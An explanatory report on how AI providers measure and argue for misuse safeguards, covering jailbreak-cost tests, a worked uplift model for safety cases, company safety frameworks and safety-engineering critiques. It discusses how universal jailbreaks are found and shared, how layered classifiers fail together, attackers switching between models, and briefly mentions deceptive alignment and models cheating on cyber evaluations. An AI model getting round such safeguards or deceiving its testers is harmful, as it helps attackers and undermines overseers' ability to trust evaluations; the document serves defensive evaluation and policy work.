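Providers usually combine these controls and hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. A second layer adds less protection the more often it fails on the same attacks as the first.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Now suppose that 30% of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers at once. This shared cause lets through 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of attacks. Each layer misses another 7% for unrelated reasons, so both miss a further 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49%. Together, the two layers miss about 3.5% of attacks, three and a half times the independent estimate. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower the figure only to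 about 3.0%, because the shared cause would defeat that layer too.

Layers can share a weakness in several ways. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to have the same blind spots. If the provider's written rules leave out a kind of harm, every classifier built on those rules may miss it. If someone forgets to connect a product to the safeguards, that product bypasses all of them. Vetting can also weaken other layers, because vetted accounts face fewer restrictions. Someone who takes over such an account gets past the identity check and some of the classifiers at once.

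Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence of independence between layers. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the scores of their probe and a text classifier agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped clearly more attacks than using either alone, while combining two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. This supports using layers of different kinds. But the probe and the classifiers were trained on the same type of data, so a gap in that data could still cause both to miss the same attacks.

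A developer can run all the layers on the same attacks and count how many get past every layer, rather than assume that the layers fail independently. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls separately and together, because controls that work well alone can still leave a weakness when combined. The failure rate measured this way is an average over the tested attacks. The real rate could be higher, because a determined attacker will keep looking for a weakness that the layers share.

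### How long safeguards hold against expert testers

A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a system's safeguards for most harmful requests in a given area. Expert testers have found so many that a provider can hardly claim none exists for its system. Testers now often measure how much effort it takes to find one.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a test of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, used software to recombine them into new attacks, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal attack. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area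 tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and doesn't treat a good result as proof of security. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. An organised group could also afford $14,000. The price would be better evidence if the provider could show that its monitoring would detect and stop a search for jailbreaks, since an attacker who tries thousands of harmful prompts is easier to spot than one who sends a few.

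The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks safeguards in cooperation with the companies that build them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of testing. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

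However, the time needed to break a system's safeguards had risen. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using an already public weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the progress to better safety training, more real-time monitoring, and companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

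Progress was uneven, and some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Evidence that a model's biology safeguards are strong therefore can't support a claim about cyberattacks or fraud. Developers also can't expect safeguards to improve by themselves as models become more capable. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance depended mainly on how much work the company had put into its defences.

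A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to bypass won't stop a determined group that includes an expert. It may stop people without that skill, and it gives monitoring more time to detect them. Whether that is enough depends on who is likely to attack and how much harm they could do. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore proposes including the measured effort in an estimate of the overall risk.

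### Quick updates, stolen weights and open models

Controls around the model have practical advantages over changes to the model. A provider can respond to a newly reported jailbreak by adding a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can also give verified virologists answers that it withholds from everyone else. Most people rarely notice the controls if refusal rates stay near the 0.05% that Anthropic measured. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data would be more permanent, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that the same biological knowledge helps researchers develop vaccines. Deleting all of it would make the model much less useful to them.

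These advantages last only while the provider alone runs the model. A thief can run a stolen copy without the controls, so tests of the controls on the provider's own service are no evidence about what a thief could do.

Developers who publish their weights give up the same controls from the start. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI sees early signs that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep open-weight models from learning dangerous skills, but it isn't yet clear how well this works in practice.

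Open-weight models also limit what the controls on a closed model can achieve, because an attacker blocked by a strong classifier can switch to an open-weight model that has none. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Neither figure measures how much the models help with biological weapons, for which the gap could be shorter or longer.

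If the gap for a dangerous capability is similar, safeguards on the leading closed models delay its spread by some months. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer. Software companies could use it to fix the weaknesses that the new models find, and governments could use it to prepare for attacks. A provider can reasonably count the delay as a benefit of its safeguards, but it can't claim that they will keep the capability from attackers once an open-weight model has it too.

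## May 2025: a worked safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposed a way to turn measurements such as AISI's seven hours of expert work into an estimate of expected harm. A company can't decide whether to release a model from such a measurement alone. Three of the paper's six authors worked at AISI, and Clymer had led the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into four families.

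Clymer and colleagues use a hypothetical developer, model and set of test results to give real developers a template. The paper follows the process in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Google DeepMind had outlined a similar kind of case in April, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for models whose dangerous capabilities require explicit protections. Clymer and colleagues went further by working through the argument to a numerical result.

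### What the developer claims

The developer's tests show that its assistant, without safeguards, could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, which rules out an inability argument. The developer instead claims that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less expected harm per year than a fixed limit, measured for example in deaths or financial damage. To set this limit, the developer has to translate the risk levels in its safety policy into numbers, a step that OpenAI's framework from the previous month left out.

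The case covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards are trained refusals, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, and bans for users who keep making suspicious requests. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice, and retrains its models against known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

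In simplified form, the claims fit together like this:

- Top claim: the assistant adds less expected harm than the limit allows.
  - It could exceed the limit only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. Evidence: expert assessment of capability tests.
  - With the safeguards on, harm along that route stays below the limit.
    - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month of noticing the problem. Evidence: its written policies.
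    - Its evaluations don't understate the harm to expect a month from now, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Evidence: red teaming, the uplift model and expert judgement.
    - That forecast is below the limit.
  - The safeguards stay in place. Evidence: the developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them.

The last claim has little support. Neither piece of evidence covers the case where a developer leaves a safeguard off by mistake, and the rest of the argument fails if that happens.

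### Measuring what evasion costs

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, because those staff might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to give to testers, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to show that its safeguards work equally well against both.

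A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Testers may rephrase a request, split it up, or assemble an answer from several conversations, and they may start with whichever requests look easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against hours of work, and the developer combines these curves and extrapolates them.

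The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because banning testers would slow the test and make its results more erratic. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds time to that tester's score instead. To estimate how much time to add, the developer has a second red team try to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The patching schedule also has to be adjusted, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the daily retraining. A real novice would gain little from so many answers at once, because most of the work happens away from the computer. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, on the assumption that a novice can't use more than three answers a day.

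AISI's figure of seven hours measures the time to the first universal jailbreak. It is not yet a curve of this kind, because the effort a whole project takes depends on how long that jailbreak keeps working.

### From evasion cost to expected harm

The uplift model compares expected harm with and without the assistant. It has seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
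| a | Attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time novices will invest | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests per unit of time with the unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
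| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

The formulas are:

- Harm without the assistant: R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
- Harm with the guarded assistant: R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
- Uplift: U = R_post − R_none

Each integral is the average chance of success across novices who give up at different times. To get p_post, the chance of success with the guarded assistant, the developer stretches the unguarded curve:

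- p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who makes r requests has the same chance of success as before but takes longer to reach it. In this model, safeguards reduce harm only because some people give up before they finish.

Only one of the seven inputs comes from testing the safeguards. Human uplift trials can inform the two success curves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one group works with the model and a control group works without it. Such trials can also give a rough idea of how much ordinary refusals slow users down. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A few extra messages would add very little time to a project lasting several months.

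### One run with numbers

The paper gives no default values for these inputs and refers readers to an interactive website for its example settings. The numbers below are invented, and the run simplifies the model by assuming that every novice needs the same amount of effort to evade the safeguards.

Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. A novice who completes the project has a 2% chance of success, and one who gives up earlier has none. Nobody gives up in the first two weeks, half have given up by week 10, and half of those remaining give up every ten weeks after that. Expected deaths per year are then 200 (10 × 1,000 × 0.02) times the share of novices who last long enough to finish.

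- Without the assistant, the project takes 50 weeks. About 3% of novices last that long, which gives about 6 deaths a year.
- With the unguarded assistant, it takes 50 requests at one per working day, or 10 weeks. Half of the novices finish, which gives 100 deaths a year. The uplift is 94.
- With safeguards, a novice needs two working days to find a bypass, and the developer fixes each bypass within a working day of its first use. Each request therefore needs a new bypass. The 50 bypasses take 100 days, or 20 weeks, and the project takes 30 weeks. One novice in eight finishes, which gives 25 deaths a year and an uplift of 19.

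The next table varies the time needed to find a bypass and then the time needed to fix it.

| Working days to find a bypass | Working days until the fix | Bypasses needed | Length of project (weeks) | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | – | 0 | 10 | 94 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 20 | 44 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 70 |
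| 2 | 20 | 3 | 11.2 | 86 |

Taking two days instead of one to fix a bypass does the same damage as halving the time needed to find one. The result depends on the ratio of the two times, because a bypass that lasts twice as long can be used for twice as many requests. In practice, the time to a fix may well vary more. A developer would have to work hard to make bypasses five times harder to find, but could easily take a week rather than a day to notice and fix one. In this example, the safeguards prevent 75 deaths a year if a fix takes one day and 24 if it takes five. A red-team result is therefore little guide to the remaining risk without the provider's record of how fast it fixes bypasses.

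At four days per bypass, the guarded project would take 50 weeks, the same as without the assistant, so the uplift would be zero. If bypasses take longer than that, the formula gives a negative uplift, which would mean that novices do worse with the guarded assistant than on their own. In practice they would stop using it, so a developer should count any negative result as zero.

The uplift also depends on how long novices keep trying, which no test of the safeguards can measure. If the number still trying halved every 20 weeks instead of every 10, the uplift with a two-day search and a one-day fix would be 35 deaths a year instead of 19.

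### Keeping the estimate current

An estimate made before release can go out of date quickly, since many more people can attack a released model than a red team can include. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated harm is below the limit. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available, and lets the team search social media and black markets for bypasses, as real attackers would. If an evaluation predicts that harm will exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

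The one-month response time is an arbitrary placeholder. The paper tests whether it is short enough by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Harm rises gradually to the level expected without safeguards, because novices still need time to do the work. In this example, harm takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that could restrict access within one month would act in time.

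That margin depends on how far below the limit the developer starts. Suppose the limit in the invented run above is 20 added deaths a year and the current estimate is 19. A universal jailbreak then appears, and novices partway through their projects begin to work three times as fast. If successes count on the day an attempt ends, as in the paper's simulation, the added harm passes the limit within three days and reaches an annual rate of 37 deaths after four weeks. If the limit were 50, the added harm would take almost six weeks to pass it.

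The safety case requires the worst-case forecast for the next month to stay below the limit, so it would fail with a limit of 20 even though the current estimate is acceptable. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the current estimate and the forecast. The developer can pass by improving the safeguards, responding faster, or accepting a higher limit, but accepting a higher limit doesn't make anyone safer.

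Clymer and colleagues also recommend that staff practise the response in drills. Restricting access is the last resort, but in June 2026 a reported bypass led to the withdrawal of a newly released model.

With this approach, a monthly or even weekly response comes too late if an attacker can do serious damage within days or with a handful of answers. The paper leaves such threats as an open question. It also says the approach is likely to be difficult to apply where there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests can represent them all. It suggests testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless uses, and arguing that an attacker who fails at those would fail at the others too. Both problems seem more likely to arise with cyberattacks than with a months-long attempt to make a pathogen.

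### Testers, bans and shared bypasses

If the red team is worse than real attackers at evading the safeguards, the developer will overestimate the effort evasion takes and underestimate the harm. In the example, mistaking a one-day search for a two-day search would lower the estimated harm from 44 deaths to 19.

Clymer and colleagues want testers who are on average more competent than novice attackers and have at least the same money, tools and information. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors may not hold shares in the company. A public bounty brings in people with other approaches.

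These precautions are sensible, and the restriction to novices makes the comparison easier to defend, but they can't guarantee that the testers choose the attacks that matter. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on how the choice of attack strategy can make evaluations of monitors misleading. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the pace of development makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on how well they work.

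The case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. In 2025, the paper gave two reasons for this: language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices. The second reason still seems reasonable. The first needs fresh evidence for each new model, especially since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

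Bans slow an attacker down only if the provider notices the suspicious requests and the attacker struggles to get a new account. Suppose a novice in the example is banned five times and loses a week each time. The project then takes 35 weeks, and added deaths fall from 19 to 11 a year. If the novice can buy a stolen account in an hour, almost all of that benefit disappears. Testers can't legally find out how easy it is to use a stolen identity, so the estimates for illegal methods rely on expert judgement. A bypass that also hides the request from the classifiers leads to no ban, so the developer shouldn't add time for bans that its monitoring would not have triggered.

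The uplift model treats attempts as independent. That assumption fails when people share bypasses, because one person's discovery can reduce everyone else's search time to almost nothing. The safety case addresses this with the bounty, the black-market purchases and the simulated collapse of the safeguards. These measures work best if bypasses appear where the developer can see them.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a post on a personal blog, argues that using a jailbreak reduces its value, because use makes it easier to discover and fix. An attacker might therefore save a good one, particularly if more capable models are on the way. A secret jailbreak helps fewer people than a public one, but the developer's estimate would miss it until someone used or sold it. A month with no new jailbreaks detected would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards were working.

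Fixing one bypass at a time also achieves little if there are many others. According to AI Frontiers, combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. For models like those, attackers could find the next bypass almost immediately, and rapid patching would then add hardly any delay.

### Users who switch to another model

The baseline in the uplift model is a world without this particular assistant but with other companies' models, so any help those models give counts as existing risk. Suppose a rival's model lets a novice complete the example project in 30 weeks, the same time it takes with the guarded assistant. Harm without the assistant is then 25 deaths a year instead of 6, and the assistant's uplift falls from 19 to zero. This improves the provider's safety case even though the provider has done nothing and the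 public is no safer.

The comparison is fair for a company deciding whether its own release increases harm, but a regulator who cares about total harm would also want to see the baseline and which models it includes.

Attackers could realistically switch to another company's model, since some companies' safeguards are much weaker than others'. They could also divide the work, sending the harmless-looking parts to a strong, well-guarded model and the rest to a weaker one. The model in Clymer and colleagues assumes that safeguards slow novices down without changing their requests or the order in which they make them. Their red team may use other AI models, but this would reveal some of these combinations only if the scoring gives testers a reason to look for them.

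### Attempts too rare to count

The hardest inputs to defend are the number of attempts and the damage each success would do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest such attack in modern American history. This record suggests that few capable people want to attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would try if the work became easier.

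GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an example of such an estimate, based on historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. In its scenario, AI increases the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

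Such an estimate is hard to check against history. The chance of 25 years without an epidemic of this kind is 96% at an annual probability of 0.15% and 78% at 1.0%, so going that long without one would be unsurprising either way. A developer also can't wait 25 years to find out which figure was right.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions, "some of which are false", and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the harm. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, as long as people don't trust it too much when the conclusion depends on its details.

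That defence works better for comparing safeguards than for showing that harm is below a fixed limit. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every result, so they cancel out when a developer compares two sets of safeguards. In the example, safeguards with a two-day search and a one-day fix remove 80% of the added harm whether novices make one attempt a year or a hundred. That figure falls to 67% if half the remaining novices give up every 20 weeks. A claim that harm is below a fixed limit needs all the inputs to be about right, or wrong in a way that overstates the harm.

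The model holds the number of attempts constant, but this may also depend on the assistant. A chatbot that makes an attack look feasible could encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which models nine cyberattack scenarios, allows for this by splitting the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also estimates attackers' willingness separately from their ability. In its pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. These models are more flexible, but they still rely on judgement about events with few precedents.

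### Thresholds and later work

AISI wants thresholds despite these uncertainties. It reasons that a company that knows how much risk corresponds to a given level of safeguard performance can make decisions about release and access whose reasoning others can follow. Without a threshold, a company can call almost any red-team result good enough after the fact. A developer could set the threshold in terms other than deaths, by using the uplift model once to work out how many days of evasion a project must require and how quickly staff must fix a bypass, and then tracking those two figures. An outsider could check them far more easily than an estimate of how many people might try to start an epidemic.

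The method has not yet become a common standard. As of November 23, 2026, AISI's list of research posts included no revised version of the misuse case. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and published its own draft. It also opened a programme for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. This could provide the continuing signal that the safety case needs, if the company also records how long each jailbreak took to find and fix. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) addresses the related problem of measuring how useful and risky biology assistants are with their safeguards in place.

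## December 2025 to May 2026: company frameworks, new laws and the safety engineers' objections

The example safety case of May 2025 only works if the developer has set a limit on expected harm and promised to act when a forecast exceeds it. By the end of that year, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will handle severe risks, and none had put such a limit in writing. The frameworks had begun as voluntary promises, but California, New York and the European Union were now attaching legal duties to them.

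### What the frameworks promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The criteria come from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation and fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

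Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the gap is not due to unsolved technical problems.

On safeguards against misuse, which the study calls deployment measures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared first place with 40%. The individual criteria, together with two on the targets that safeguards should meet, show where the promises give out:

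| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| A target for the safeguards, in words | 75% | OpenAI |
| A measurable target | 10% | No company scored higher |
| Precisely defined safeguards | 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Google DeepMind |
| Proof that the safeguards meet the target | 25% | Six companies |
| Outside verification of that proof | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |

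OpenAI's framework set the clearest targets for safeguards, covering resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring and vetted access. For models with High capability, it described "potential safeguards" and tests of their effectiveness in some detail, but did not commit OpenAI to any of them.

There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a provider should be free to replace a classifier with a better one. But the replacement then has to meet a measurable target. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and found no such target in any framework.

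The study covers documents, so it may underrate a company with good unpublished practices and overrate one that ignores its promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. A framework can also earn points for a threshold that is set too high to catch anything. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking also depends on what is measured. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks at practice more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scores are most useful as a measure of how far an outsider could hold each company to its commitments.

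### The objections from safety engineering

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticised the safety cases themselves, first for their timing. A typical AI safety case starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because testers found nothing bad enough to block the release. By then the developer has made decisions that affect how dangerous the model is, such as which biological texts to leave out of the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read. A safety engineer would want the case to include those decisions and to keep covering the system until it is retired.

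They also object to the order of work. Safety engineers begin by listing hazards, or potential sources of harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and name someone who accepts what remains. They then record the result in the safety argument. AI researchers have published argument templates instead, and in 2024 Clymer and colleagues suggested turning such arguments into fixed standards. A developer can't learn from a template which hazards its own system has. Feakins and colleagues also question definitions under which only catastrophes count, asking whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

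Another criticism is that the cyber inability template cites evidence directly for one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without arguing why that evidence is enough. For a safety engineer, that argument is the main point of a safety case.

Safety engineers learned some of this from their own profession's failures. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review of 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases like this, which confirm what everyone involved already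 believes. Another safety engineer, Tim Kelly, had complained in 2008 of safety cases that become "shelf-ware" once the system is in service.

An AI company that has announced a launch date is in a similar position to the Nimrod's assessors, because it expects to conclude that the system is safe and its own staff write the safety case. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does this.

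### A case built from hazards

To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues sketch a case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments that about three quarters of British military aircraft used by 2014. Its outline is as follows:

- Goal: the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
  - Hazardous event: the model provides chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capabilities.
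    - Controls during development, with evidence.
    - Controls at deployment, with evidence.
    - Controls after deployment, with evidence.
  - Hazardous event: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.
    - The same three stages, each with evidence.

For the weapons hazard, they work through a simple example of risk reduction. The capability comes from the training data, which is too large for anyone to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named risk owner has to accept it or pay for more protection. The owner also has to accept any new problem the controls create. For instance, training on human feedback can make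 a model more inclined to flatter its users.

British regulation requires the owner to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner may stop reducing risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Unlike the fixed limit in the May 2025 example, this rule would require a provider to adopt a cheap improvement even if its risk estimate were already comfortably below its limit.

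The sketch also has gaps. Its two hazards come from the existing AI literature, and its evidence comes from published research, including Anthropic's work on classifiers, rather than from one real system. It gives no figure for the remaining risk. It shows how a hazard-first case would be structured but leaves open whether a developer could complete one.

The most practical suggestion may be the hazard log, a running list of hazards with the action assigned to each. A provider of a hosted model could list "a product reaches the model without passing through the classifiers" as a hazard and make someone responsible for checking for it. The example case of May 2025 contained little about that failure.

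### Replies open to the developers

A company can decide which data to filter and which products need classifiers well before launch, and can write down why. It could argue that tests of the model's capabilities have to come late, because nobody can predict a model's abilities from its design the way an aircraft designer can calculate the load on a wing before it is built. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they doubt that the mathematical methods engineers use to verify software will work on large models.

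The gap in the order of work is smaller than the critique implies. The cyber template begins with the choice of threat models, and Feakins and colleagues concede that a threat model is much like what they call a hazardous event. In the example misuse case, a red team also keeps working after release. The main thing AI developers lack is a way to find hazards that nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in the frameworks, where no company scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk.

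Evidence gathered after launch is also more legitimate for controls around a model than it would be for an aircraft. A provider can change a classifier every week, so much of the relevant evidence only exists once the service is running: which traffic the classifier covers, how often it fails, and how fast staff fix a bypass. A safety case that tracks this evidence would meet the engineers' demand for a document that covers the system's life, unlike a report that a company publishes at launch and never revises.

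A structured argument seems useful whether or not it follows the nuclear industry's methods, but a developer who makes this defence should stop citing the nuclear industry's record as a reason to trust the result.

### Anthropic drops its fixed requirements

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under those recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. The recommendations suggest likely measures but no longer prescribe a fixed list.

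In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, stronger models are available. Two weeks earlier, on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) had said that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold for AI research, but that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold increasingly required subjective judgements.

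The other reasons were political and competitive. Governments had acted slowly, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic also listed what had worked, beginning with how the fixed requirements had pushed it to develop better classifiers. Although it is giving up fixed requirements, Anthropic hopes to keep the pressure on itself with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which it will grade its own progress. It says these goals are not hard commitments.

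Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps a minimum standard for protections against biological and chemical weapons. The company promises to maintain or improve its current protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for trusted users, red teaming and bug bounties. This promise doesn't establish that protections designed for the models of 2025 are enough for stronger ones, so the argument that they are enough matters.

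The change was also less sudden than it looked. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin in its capability tests because it couldn't predict such margins reliably. It also replaced detailed safeguard requirements with descriptions of the outcome the safeguards should achieve.

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the new version, argues that people who thought Anthropic had permanently bound itself to the policy were mistaken, because the company could always revise it and had said so.

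In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, because they will be in a hurry to release something and should expect to find excuses. He now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to move a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions about what to release, and he accepts that rules sometimes have to become more lenient.

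Stelling and colleagues assessed an earlier version of the policy, but one of their worries also applies to this version. If every company judges its risks relative to its competitors, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

Karnofsky is right about the old policy's wording. But if Anthropic could always change its requirements, a promise of future safeguards was never strong evidence of safety, and outsiders have more reason to examine the evidence the company can provide about its current safeguards.

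### Risk Reports, redactions and external review

Anthropic now publishes that evidence in Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about the models' capabilities, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and report noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from the previous report's description. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members.

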